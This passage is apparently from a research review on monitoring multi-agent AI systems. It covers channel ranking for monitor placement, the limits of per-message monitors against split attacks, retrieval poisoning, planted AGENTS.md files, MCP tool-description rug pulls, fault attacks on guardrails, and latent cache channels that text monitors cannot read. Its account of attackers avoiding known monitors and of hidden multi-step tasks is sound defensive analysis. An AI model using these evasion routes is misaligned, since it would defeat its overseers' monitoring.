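If the check succeeds, someone who holds the private key signed exactly this message. Changing one digit of the account number would make the check fail. Signatures would have exposed the alterations in the tests by He and Yan, as long as the attacker controlled only the network and held no agent's key.

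A signature does not prove that a message is true or safe. A compromised records agent can sign a false account number with its own valid key, and an uncompromised reader agent can sign its summary of a forged email. In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, a design from the telecoms company Orange, Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) write that an authenticated channel does not guarantee that what an agent delegates still fits the task it was authorised to do.

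The design by Budzyn and colleagues adds zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that a message obeys a stated rule, such as a payment limit, without revealing the private data behind it. But they concede that a malicious or invented result still produces a valid proof if it obeys the rule. Their paper describes the architecture but does not test it against attacks.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports such a test, run in November on a simulated medical claim. A request passed from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and then to an insurer's. Each agent signed its own requests, and a separate record carried the original authorisation along the chain. The checks rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack, including forged senders, altered amounts and repeated requests. The exception came from a separate test of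 the check on the delegation path, which failed to detect that an agent had widened the permission it passed on.

The team then let the hospital's agent misbehave with its legitimate keys. It raised the authorised amount from €120 to €9,000, and the request passed the insurer's checks. This was possible because the agents shared one secret key for protecting the authorisation record, so any of them could rewrite it. Donno and colleagues call for a record that receivers can trace to its origin and for a rule that each handover may only narrow the permission. With S for the scope of a permission, the rule is

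Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

These changes would stop the hospital's agent from raising the limit, but they would not help if the patient's agent had authorised €9,000 at the start because of a forged document.

The common standard for such messages, the Agent2Agent protocol, requires less than this. Version 1.0 authenticates each step separately, so the last agent in a chain cannot verify who made the original request. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) identified 11 weaknesses in this version that an authenticated party could exploit while obeying every rule, even if everyone had switched on all the optional protections. One is that agents advertise skills that nobody has verified. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a study of those advertisements, also treats where they come from and whether their content can be trusted as separate matters.

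### Corrupting one channel at a time

Signatures don't check a message's content, so a firm still needs monitors that read messages, and has to decide where to put them. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking the channels in advance and a test of whether the ranking is right.

The test starts with tasks that the system completes correctly. The researchers run each task again, but on one channel a language model replaces the messages with relevant but false information. All the agents otherwise work normally and may notice the error, ignore it or spread it. The researchers then move to the next channel and repeat the process. For a channel e,

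attack success(e) = tasks that become wrong ÷ tasks that were right before

In the main scenario, five agents decide whether a customer should get a refund, an exchange or a repair. One agent talks to the customer, and the others handle the order database, the company's policy, the transaction and the final decision. Each sees only the records it needs. Only the database agent has the order, so a false report from it can turn a refusal into an approval.

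The average success rate in this scenario ranged from about 35% in a chain to about 10% in a mesh. Li and colleagues ranked the channels by number of successful attacks and found that the top 20% of channels accounted for 59% of the successes on average. That share would have been 20% if every channel had the same number of successes. Some of the gap is probably due to chance, because the scenario has only 20 tasks and ranking channels after the attacks puts those with more successes by luck at the top.

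### Eight features and an average of ranks

A firm cannot wait for attacks to find out which channels matter. MESA therefore uses only the graph and some ordinary runs without attacks. It gives each channel a rank on eight features:

| Feature | What it measures | Effect on risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | Share of shortest routes that use the channel | Raises it |
| Bottleneck | Length of the detour if the channel is gone | Raises it |
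| Bridge | Whether no detour exists | Raises it |
| Endpoint connections | Links of the better-connected agent at either end | Lowers it |
| Sender's outgoing channels | How widely the sender distributes information | Lowers it |
| Receiver's incoming channels | How many sources the receiver can compare | Lowers it |
| Removal | Fall in accuracy without the channel | Raises it |
| Masking | Fall in accuracy when its messages contain no information | Raises it |

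The first six come from the graph and require no runs. Removal and masking show whether the system depends on what the channel carries. Li and colleagues dropped three other candidates, including the distance between the receiver and the final decision, which made the ranking worse.

To combine features with different units, the method converts most of them to ranks between 0 and 1 within one system. The bridge feature is already either 0 or 1. It reverses the features that lower the risk, so that 1 always means the greatest danger, and takes the plain average:

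score(e) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₈) ÷ 8

Suppose a system has five channels, each ranked on three features. A channel that ranks first on masking scores 1, and ranking third on betweenness gives it 0.5. The ranking for the number of other sources its receiver has is reversed, so if the receiver has the fewest, the channel scores 1 again. Its average is 0.83. The researchers also tried weights fitted to the results of earlier attacks, but these did no better than the plain average on new structures and models.

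### Coverage and prevention

Li and colleagues then measured coverage, the share of successful attacks that had entered through the selected channels. For customer service, with three small open models and five structures, the results were:

| How the channels are chosen | Attacks covered by 10% of channels | Attacks covered by 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| By graph features alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
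| By MESA | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The best possible choice of 10% of the channels, made with full knowledge of the attack results, would have covered 39.6% of the attacks, so the ranking comes fairly close to the limit. The systems were tiny, with 4 to 14 channels, so the top 10% meant one channel in every structure except the largest, where it meant two. This is why a random choice covered more than 10% of the attacks.

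The graph features alone did hardly better than chance. Nearly all the improvement came from removing channels and masking messages, so what a channel carries matters more than its position. Consistent with this, the ranking covered only 1.2 percentage points more than a random choice when agents wrote software from a specification that all of them could read. It also had little predictive value in two denser graphs with random connections.

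Coverage assumes that a monitor catches everything that enters a selected channel. To see what a real monitor would do, the team added a detector that compares each message with what the receiver knows from other sources and removes messages that seem to conflict with it.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| MESA's top fifth | 32.2% | 93.3% |
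| MESA's top two fifths | 33.1% | 92.0% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Protecting the fifth of channels that MESA ranked highest prevented more than twice as many attacks as protecting a random fifth, and almost as many as protecting every channel. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten combinations of model and structure, and the uncertainty range for MESA's top fifth (21% to 44%) overlaps the range for the random fifth (0% to 29%).

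The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages in either case. These false alarms are more likely to spoil the task on important channels, which are also where a monitor can do the most good.

More than two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded when the detector monitored MESA's top fifth of channels, and extending it to every channel hardly helped. The weak point here is the detector, and better placement cannot make up for a monitor that misses false messages or causes as many tasks to fail as it saves.

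### Attackers who choose their channel

All these percentages weight every channel equally as the starting point of an attack, but real attackers use the channels they can reach. The most damaging channels were usually internal, and attacks on them succeeded around 70% of the time in a ring. Corrupting these channels directly requires access to the network or control of an agent. Attacks on channels that begin with customers' messages or with records that customers can edit succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. False database records did more harm than false statements by customers because the other agents treated the records as facts.

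When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to reachable channels, protecting the top-ranked channel lowered the attack's success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in a hub and from 5% to 3% in a chain, but made no difference in a ring or a mesh. Some of the concentration of risk therefore involves attackers who are already inside the system, and is less relevant to a firm concerned about a forged email.

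An attacker who learns which channels have monitors can avoid them. In one test, the defender protected two channels and the attacker corrupted three. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew only the ranking and so targeted the protected channels. When the attacker also knew which channels were protected and used the next ones in the ranking instead, the success rate was 58.3%. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run reduced that rate to 47.8%. The ranking is useful to attackers and should stay secret.

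The results support ranking channels in systems where each agent holds different information, as in the invoice example. A chokepoint offers stronger protection because an attacker cannot go around it. If only the payer can send money, a gate on its payment call covers every route through the graph. Ranking is more useful for harm that cannot be detected from any final action, such as a bad recommendation to a manager.

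### Larger systems and freer attackers

Li and colleagues have shown that harm is concentrated in a few channels when someone corrupts the channels one at a time. Whether a firm can rely on this finding depends on what happens when attackers choose which channels to corrupt. Researchers could test this on working systems with dozens of agents and current models, fixing the ranking of channels by risk before any attack begins. The attackers would see the ranking and where the monitors are, but would have only the access of an outsider, a supplier or a compromised agent. They should also be free to spread an attack over several messages.

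The experimenters should test each system against several attacker goals, such as causing a wrong payment, leaking a document or making the system refuse to work. If the top-ranked channels differed for each goal, as ChatDev's results suggest they might, protecting a few would leave the others open. The experimenters should also run the same attacks with a gate on the final action and no other monitor, to learn how much the monitors on the top-ranked channels add.

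If protecting a fifth of the channels stopped most attacks, and attackers who then switched to the other channels rarely succeeded, a firm would be justified in watching only that fifth. If attackers did nearly as well after switching, the ranking of channels would still help the firm decide what to test and repair first, but it could not justify leaving the remaining channels unwatched.

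## Is harm visible in a single message?

MESA's ranking helps a firm choose which channels to watch, but even on a well-chosen channel, a monitor that reads one message at a time can miss harm that no single message shows.

Suppose one agent reports that employee 4471 earns €83,000, and another reports that employee 4471 is Maria Lopez. The firm may let many people read either message, since a salary without a name doesn't identify anyone and the staff list isn't secret. But anyone who reads both messages learns what Maria Lopez earns.

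Database engineers have known for decades that items can be harmless separately but sensitive together. *NCSC Technical Report 005*, a 1990s US government report by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, gives names and salaries as a traditional example. It describes such cases as manageable because a designer can protect the link between the two items instead of the items themselves. But when many items of the same kind become sensitive together, it describes effective controls as still a research problem. Splitting one large invoice into several small ones exploits a similar weakness, since each payment stays below the approval limit and only the total exceeds it.

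### A limit on checking one message at a time

In July 2026, Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, derived a limit that applies to every monitor that sees only one message. It depends on how different harmless and hostile messages look to the monitor. For any set S of possible messages, let P(S) be the share of harmless messages that fall in S and Q(S) the share of hostile ones. The total variation distance between the two kinds is the largest gap that any choice of S can produce:

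TV = max |Q(S) − P(S)|

The distance is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

The limit follows in one step. Let S be the set of messages that a monitor flags. Its detection rate is then Q(S) and its false positive rate is P(S), so

detection rate − false positive rate = Q(S) − P(S) ≤ TV

A monitor that decides partly at random does no better, because its gap is an average of the gaps for several such sets, and an average cannot exceed the largest gap.

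Suppose 1% of harmless messages and 6% of hostile ones mention new bank details, and the two kinds do not differ in any other way. The distance between them is 0.05. A monitor that flags every mention of new bank details detects 6% of hostile messages with a 1% false positive rate. No monitor with the same false positive rate can detect more, whether it is a list of keywords or the most capable language model. If 20% of harmless messages and 25% of hostile ones mentioned new bank details, the distance would still be 0.05, but a monitor limited to a 1% false positive rate could flag only one mention in twenty and would detect 1.25% of hostile messages. At this distance, no monitor can have an AUROC above 0.55.

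An attack that needs several messages gives the monitor several chances to catch it. With three independent messages at the first set of rates, the chance of flagging at least one rises to 17%, but three harmless messages trigger at least one false alarm 3% of the time.

A firm cannot measure the distance directly from its logs, but a working detector puts a lower bound on it. For example, a detector that catches 60% of attacks with 1% false alarms shows that the distance is at least 0.59. If every detector tried so far has failed, the distance could still be large, because a better detector may exist.

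The limit also does not apply to a monitor that reads messages together. Suppose the staff number in a salary message never matches the one in the next name message in ordinary traffic, but always does in a breach. If every number is equally common in both cases, a single message looks the same in a breach as in ordinary traffic, so its distance is zero. The distance for the pair is one, so a monitor that compares the two numbers can catch every breach.

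Hu and Wang's experiments on multi-agent systems are consistent with this. When an attack was divided among several messages, checks on single messages still worked as long as at least one message showed a sign of the attack. When each message looked ordinary, those checks did no better than chance. A monitor could detect attacks again when it examined the combined result in a form that showed what it would do, but collecting all the messages in one place was not enough. The experiments mainly concerned harmful programs. Hu and Wang think the main open problem is finding the right form for other results, such as plans or commitments in ordinary language.

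### Agents that each guard one table

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested whether agents can protect information that none of them holds in full. In 119 scenarios, each agent had one table, such as one linking customer numbers to names or one linking them to purchases, and another agent questioned them in turn. Some combinations revealed a secret, such as a named customer's worries about heart disease, while others were harmless and useful. The questioner received a correct plan in advance, so the results are closer to a worst case than to everyday use.

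In the table, the first figure is the share of harmful combinations in which the questioner failed to learn the secret, and the second is the share of harmless combinations that succeeded.

| What each agent considered | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations | 36% / 76% | 34% / 67% | 76% / 64% |
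| Also its own earlier exchanges | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| The same, with several votes by one agent | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| The same, with votes and exchanges shared among agents | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

In the first row, harmful combinations failed as often as harmless ones for Qwen3-32B (31%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (34%). Using only their own data, these agents could not tell the two apart, but GPT-5 could. With the list and its own history, GPT-5 stopped 92% of harmful combinations without losing more harmless work.

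Sharing histories explains less of the improvement than Patil and colleagues suggest. For the two weaker models, having one agent vote several times without sharing stopped at least as many harmful combinations as sharing did, probably because a single vote was enough to block. Sharing mainly preserved useful work, raising the success of harmless combinations from 57% to 70% for Qwen3-32B and from 61% to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every method except the first also relied on a list of sensitive combinations that someone had to write.

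### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

A firm might compute such a list from simpler rules. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a paper from March, proposes a way to do this. A capability is anything a system can do or find out. A rule states that certain capabilities, held together, give the system another one. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when

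cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

which means that nothing forbidden is within reach.

Spera's theorem states that two safe sets can become unsafe when combined, and three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let s be access to salaries by staff number, n access to names by staff number, and f knowledge of each named person's salary, which the firm forbids. The only rule is that s and n together give f. Then

cl({s}) = {s}

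cl({n}) = {n}

cl({s, n}) = {s, n, f}

An agent that holds only capability s is safe, and so is an agent that holds only capability n, but together they reach the forbidden result f. This cannot happen if every rule needs just one capability, because one of the two agents could then reach f alone.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers already knew of similar effects. The paper adds some evidence that joint requirements are common. Of 900 recorded tasks with several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, so the figure does not measure danger, but it suggests that a firm cannot treat combinations as rare.

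To compute the closure, a program counts the capabilities still missing for each rule and lowers the count whenever the system gains one. The rule applies when its count reaches zero. The running time is proportional to the size of the rule book, which is fast enough to be useful to an auditor. Before connecting two agents, the auditor can pool their capabilities, compute the closure and look for anything forbidden. Equivalently, the auditor can find the smallest unsafe sets in advance, here just {s, n}, and refuse any team that holds every member of one.

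Spera also defines a three-part list of what a system could safely gain. The first part contains what existing capabilities already enable in combination, with the chain of rules behind each entry so an auditor can retrace it. The second contains single additions that would enable something new without enabling anything forbidden. The third ranks possible additions by how much they would enable.

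An auditor should not rely on this list alone. The ranking does not test for safety, so it would include n for a system that already holds s. Spera's proof that the list is complete also fails on the three-capability example. A system with neither table could safely gain s, but the second part omits s because it unlocks nothing by itself. Adding each candidate one at a time and computing the closure avoids both problems, but the program can still find only combinations that follow from rules someone has written down.

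### A false claim spread over several documents

Nobody can write a rule for every way in which documents might mislead a model together. In September 2026, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, studied retrieval poisoning in which several documents each lend a little support to the same false claim. They tested 108 configurations, varying the questions, the retriever, the number of passages, the databases and the model that wrote the answers. They then estimated the average effect of each choice:

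| Change to the system | Change in attack success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adding a clean copy of the database | −8.4 |
| Poisoning that copy as well | +11.0 |
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Following links between documents instead of matching keywords | −6.4 |
| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |

A second source helped only if it was clean. The clean copy also raised the share of correct answers by 12.4 points, and poisoning it lowered the share by 11.6 points. Retrieving more passages made the attack more successful. This fits the idea that the weak hints need to appear together, but these averages do not prove it, because a single planted document is also more likely to appear among five passages than among two. Removing the planted documents one at a time would show whether the attack needs several.

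Pereira and colleagues measured visibility by scoring how openly each document promoted the false claim. Using this score, they classed most of the material from the distributed attack as normal, but far less of the material from a direct attack. This supports the view that checking documents one by one is a weak defence, but the score gives most weight to open statements of the claim, which the distributed attack was designed to limit. A test with independent filters would be more convincing, especially if some of them compared the retrieved passages with one another.

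### Scoring a run as it accumulates

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compares monitors that see only the current message with monitors that see the run so far. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts include prompt injections and harmful requests that a user has split into innocent-looking parts. The paper also marks a window in each harmful run, from the agent's first harmful step to the action that completes the goal, and records whether the monitor's first warning falls inside it. The table shows results for one monitoring model, Gemma 4, with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

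| What the monitor saw and judged | Split requests caught | First warning in the window | Injections caught | First warning in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole run, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| The whole run, judging what the requests add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |

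The first row weakens the case against single-message checks. Although the user had split the request, the agent usually took at least one action that looked harmful by itself, such as mailing stolen passwords to a stranger. Hu and Wang's limit applies only when no single message reveals the attack, and in most of these runs one did. But checking the whole run still cut the share of missed split requests from 22% to about 6%.

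Seeing more messages did not help with every attack. The monitor in the last row read every message but detected injections no better than chance, because it looked for a harmful purpose in the requests rather than in the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several software changes. Monitors that were simply given more history missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

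All the monitors mistimed warnings on split requests. Most of the mistimed warnings came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A gate that acted on them could stop innocent work. The Gemma model used as the monitor in these tests had also written the agents' side of the transcripts, which may have made its task easier, but other monitoring models showed broadly similar patterns.

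Pramod and colleagues extend the argument to systems with several agents. If an orchestrator gives each part of a harmful request to a different subagent, a monitor that follows one subagent can detect the harm no better than one that reads a single message. They recommend monitoring the orchestrator's record, which contains every part of the request. They argue for this approach but do not test it in their benchmark. It also has no direct equivalent in Patil's scenarios, where the questioner approached each agent separately and no agent inside the system saw all the questions.

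### Monitors where the pieces meet

Supporters of monitoring can accept this and still reply that the pieces of an attack must come together somewhere before they do harm, and that a monitor there can examine the whole. In the invoice system, every payment passes through the payer, so a gate there can add up what each supplier has received this month and catch a split invoice. Retrieved passages are combined in the model's input, and a report that links names to salaries has to leave the system through some channel.

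Checking for harm only once the pieces are combined may also avoid needless alarms. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (October 2026), a study of agents on long tasks, found that a breach at one point only weakly predicts eventual harm, because later agents often suppress its effects.

Detecting harm spread across several messages requires knowing where the pieces meet and what to look for there. A gate that adds up payments by supplier will miss a fraudster who uses three supplier names. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that agents may find new data sources while they work, so nobody can list the possible combinations in advance. It calls the general problem unsolved and cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of tests across 14 business scenarios.

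Labels on data do not by themselves prevent harm that comes from combining information. Under the rules of FIDES, an employee who is allowed to see the staff list and a list of salaries by staff number is also allowed to see the two combined. The firm needs a separate rule to forbid the combination.

Someone may also combine the pieces outside the system, where no monitor can detect it. Ashby and colleagues noted that many researchers assumed an adversary would use only information from the database, whereas real adversaries also use common knowledge and what they know about the organisation. A colleague who has seen the number on Maria Lopez's badge needs only the salary message to learn her salary. AI agents make such deductions easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents could work out who people were from details that did not identify anyone on their own, and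 that safeguards against this could also make the agents less useful for legitimate work.

### One harm divided in three ways

A decisive experiment would cause the same harm in three ways: through a single message, several messages from one agent, and messages from several agents. The ordinary traffic should include harmless combinations of the same data, as Patil's scenarios do, so that a monitor cannot succeed by flagging every combination. Researchers have only begun to measure this. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (September 2026) defines the risk that builds up from individually harmless actions but leaves measuring it to a later version.

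Four monitors should protect the same system, each set to stop no more than, say, 1% of ordinary runs. The first would check single messages, the second one agent's full run, the third all the agents' runs in chronological order, and the fourth only what leaves the system. The attackers should know what each monitor checks. The testers should record whether a warning comes before the harm is complete, and repeat the experiment without telling the defenders which combinations are dangerous or where they form.

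Hu and Wang's limit would matter little in practice if the first monitor did as well as the others even against these attackers, because real attacks would then be hard to divide without leaving a sign in some message. If only the third monitor did well, firms would need a common record of all their agents, including those that other companies run. But if the third monitor succeeded only when the defenders already knew the dangerous combinations, a longer record would help little, and a firm would do better to limit which data and tools a single run can combine.

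## Does everything pass through channels a monitor can read?

Every monitor discussed so far works from a record of what crossed the channels, and the record may be incomplete. Anderson's first condition for a checkpoint was that it always run, but many firms have no check on some of the paths by which agents take in information. Some newer systems also exchange messages that no person can read.

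### Paths around the monitor

Agents can pass information through shared memory without sending each other messages. For example, an agent that reads invoices might store a note that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent that makes payments might find it a week later. A monitor that reads only their messages would miss this. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites a study, AgentLeak, that lists shared memory among the internal channels that can expose private data. The evidence of attacks through memory comes mainly from demonstrations. In one, Trail of Bits used a web page to plant a false preference for a later run. Agents usually reach a memory store through a tool, so a firm can close much of this gap by monitoring that tool.

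Instruction files are harder to notice. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code load them from the folder they start in and treat them as the user's own rules, so the text appears in neither the user's request nor a tool's result. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it led a coding agent to try to install a malicious software package. Forever Security's product blocked the installation before any code ran.

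Nobody could establish how this customer's file got there. It may have come from a web page, since Forever Security showed that a page can save such a file without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts in the firm's tests. Claude Code ran it in about half, according to rulestack in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. About half of the firm's customers had run a coding agent in that folder, though customers of a company that sells this kind of protection may not be typical. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, advises people never to start an agent in a folder they do not control, and to treat instruction files like code.

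A filter on tool results would have missed the file, but a check on the agent's action worked. The case was easy because other researchers had already identified the package as malicious.

A third path opens when a tool's developer changes its description after a person has approved it, which Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) calls a rug pull. In one experiment, the company connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. Text in the adding tool's description caused the agent to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named someone else. The agent did not need to call the adding tool, so an attacker who combined this trick with a rug pull could stay out of the log that users see, which would list only trusted tools. The wrong address appeared only in the arguments of the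 email call.

Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the description, when someone approves a tool. Before each use, the software checks that

H(current description) = H(approved description)

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents a scanner for poisoned and altered tool descriptions. It uses hashes to detect alterations, but a matching hash proves only that the text has not changed. The approved text may already have contained the attack, and a server can change what a tool does without changing its description.

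There can also be gaps between logs that are each complete. Nguyen and colleagues describe a workflow of eleven tools in which one agent's screen lists three, another's lists four, and no screen lists all eleven. In another example, a person approves "Schedule follow-up emails" and triggers five tools, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. Both examples are hypothetical. The team had a language model look for threats in descriptions of multi-agent systems, and an expert reviewed the results.

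The last path runs through the software and hardware underneath the agents. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) attacked a pipeline protected by two models, one that rewrites incoming requests to disrupt attacks and a guardrail that judges whether they are safe. They used an ordinary software flaw to skip the rewriting and induced a fault in the memory hardware to change the guardrail's decision, so a harmful request reached the language model unaltered. In a second attack, a tampered database led an agent to send a user's private data to a malicious application.

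The guardrail's failure violates Anderson's second condition as well as the first, because someone tampered with the check itself. A log of such a run could contain an approval that the guardrail would never have given without the tampering, which is why Banerjee and colleagues tell defenders to look beyond model logs. Retraining the guardrail may not help, because the fault does not depend on how the model works. But an attacker must be able to disturb the computer that runs the guardrail, and a forger who can only send emails is unlikely to have that access.

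### The protocol revision of July 2026

The Model Context Protocol carries much of the traffic between agents and tools, and developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Its 28 July 2026 revision changed where firms have to check that traffic.

Under the previous edition of the protocol, a client and a server on the web first opened a session, and later requests carried a session number the server had issued. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the release candidate, explains that each request now contains everything a server needs to answer it. Any copy of the server can therefore handle any request, which makes large services easier to run. If a server has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it gives the model a handle, such as a basket number, which the model includes as an ordinary argument in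 later calls.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the change moves enforcement from the protocol to the endpoints (the programs at either end of a call), and so to the people who build and run them. A handle is only a string in the conversation, so someone who obtains one through a prompt injection can use it unless the server confirms who is presenting it. The table lists the duties Kale identifies alongside what the revised protocol lets an auditor record.

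| Change | What the operators must now do | What an auditor can record |
|---|---|---|
| No sessions | Check every request instead of the start of a session | The tool's name and the arguments of each call |
| Handles | Confirm that a handle belongs to whoever presents it | The handle, as one of the arguments |
| Interactive pages supplied by servers | Stop malicious scripts stored in those pages | Actions started from a page, which follow the same path as tool calls |
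| Long-running tasks without a session | Tie each task to an identity | The task's handle and the requests that use it |

The old design also left much to operators, and in some ways the new one is easier to audit. State that was kept in a server's session store now appears in the arguments. Web requests must name their method and tool in headers, which a gateway can read without opening the message, and servers reject requests whose headers and body do not match. But the headers do not include the arguments, so a gateway that read only headers could record that the assistant had called the payment tool but not which account it had paid.

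The revision also standardizes the names of the fields that link one step of a trace to the next, so a single record can now follow a call from the assistant through the server to whatever the server calls afterwards. This would close much of the gap between separate logs, provided that every party passes the fields on. A server may question the user only while handling a request, so an auditor can trace each question to the call behind it. However, the protocol is retiring its own logging feature. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but operators who relied on it will need to replace it.

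Clients can also keep a copy of a server's tool list for a period that the server chooses. The copy's expiry time doesn't show whether a tool description is safe, so firms still need to compare descriptions with the ones they approved.

### Comparing an agent's trace with the computer's

A firm worried about missing entries in an agent's trace can compare the trace with a second record that the agent does not write. Budzyn and colleagues distinguish application-level monitoring, which covers prompts, messages and tool calls, from system-level monitoring, which covers the programs a computer starts, the files it reads or writes and its network connections. The firm can use application-level records to see what the agent was trying to do and system-level records to see what the computer did.

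AgentSight matches what an agent's model wrote with the system events that followed. It runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, to capture those events and the encrypted traffic between the agent and its model. Budzyn and colleagues say it does this without altering or slowing the processes it observes.

If T is the set of actions in the agent's trace and O the set in the operating system's record, an auditor can look for two kinds of discrepancy:

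O \ T = actions that the computer performed but the trace omits

T \ O = actions that the trace reports but the computer never performed

The write that bypassed Gemini CLI's file check would still appear in O. So would an installation that began with a planted instruction file.

The comparison would miss the attack in Invariant Labs' email experiment, because both records would contain the same message to the attacker. Budzyn and colleagues also point out that a system-level alert alone cannot establish whether an action came from a legitimate request, a hostile prompt or a model's mistake. A firm can install system-level monitoring tools only on computers it controls, so the record does not cover a supplier's agent or a rented model.

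### Messages made of numbers

A complete record is of little use if nobody can read it. As a language model processes text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which are stored in a key-value cache. The model uses this cache to generate each new token. If one agent passes its cache to another, the second can continue from what the first has processed without receiving any text.

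Such a channel has a very high capacity. A model with 36 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for each key and each value keeps 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits per number. The token itself takes only 17 bits. As with visual tokens, this capacity is an upper limit, and most of it probably goes unused.

In Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, two different models read the same question. At each layer, a small trained network F combines the receiver's cache R with the sender's cache S and adds the result to the receiver's:

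new cache = R + F(R, S)

A learned switch determines, for each layer, whether anything is added. Exchanging caches saves time mostly because the sender doesn't have to write a message. With one pair of small models, a text exchange took 1.6 seconds, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write a note of about 80 tokens. The cache exchange took under half a second.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a system called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, and only the solver writes text. Each of the other three feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as input for up to 80 steps, then passes its cache to the next agent. Newer systems translate caches between different models. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites one from NVIDIA for models of different sizes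 in the same family.

| System | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | The same models exchanging text | About 3% to 5% more accurate, 2.5 times as fast |
| LatentMAS | Single models and agents exchanging text | Up to 14.6% more accurate, 4 to 4.3 times as fast, 71% to 84% fewer output tokens |
| NVIDIA's translator | The receiving model reading the text itself | 73% to 98% of the accuracy, reading time cut by a factor of 2.7 to 25 |

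The gains in accuracy may have little to do with communication. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, note that LatentMAS agents working in sequence were on average only 2.8% more accurate than agents exchanging text. When they gave the receiver a cache from a different question, accuracy on standard tests with Qwen3 models changed by less than 2.8 percentage points. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using the wrong cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have benefited from having some well-formed cache, regardless of its content. *LatentLens* (2026) adds that earlier work had not separated the effect of the latent channel from that of the software around the agents.

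The same audit shows that caches can carry real messages. When only the sender knew the facts needed for an answer, an 8-billion-parameter receiver was right every time with the correct cache. With an irrelevant cache, it was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. Given the cache from another question, it answered from the wrong facts in about 64% of cases. Cache-to-Cache's released software, however, showed no sign of passing on facts that only the sender knew. A firm therefore cannot tell from the size of a benchmark gain whether a latent channel carries information.

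### What a text monitor loses

If the office assistant worked like LatentMAS, a text monitor would see the employee's request and the final payment order, but nothing that the reader, the records agent or the checker had passed on. It could still check the payment, but it could not identify which agent had introduced a false account number or detect the error earlier in the run.

The receiving model may also lose some of its protection. Baser and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ignore injected instructions. When it read the outside text itself, it followed 0.4% of the injections. When a smaller model read the text and passed on its cache, the rate rose to about 30% with four standard translators and 44.2% with the worst one. The larger model had learned to represent trusted instructions and outside data differently as it read, but here the smaller model did the reading.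 A firm would face the same problem if it used a cheap agent to read emails for a well-defended one. These were small open models, so the rates for leading commercial models could be quite different.

A monitor that reads only text can miss an attack when the text is harmless. In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effects of earlier attacks by changing only the numbers inside a system while it worked on harmless text. Performance fell substantially, especially when they altered the caches that agents passed to one another, and control tests showed that random disturbance could not fully explain the drop.

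### Text, decoders and compartments

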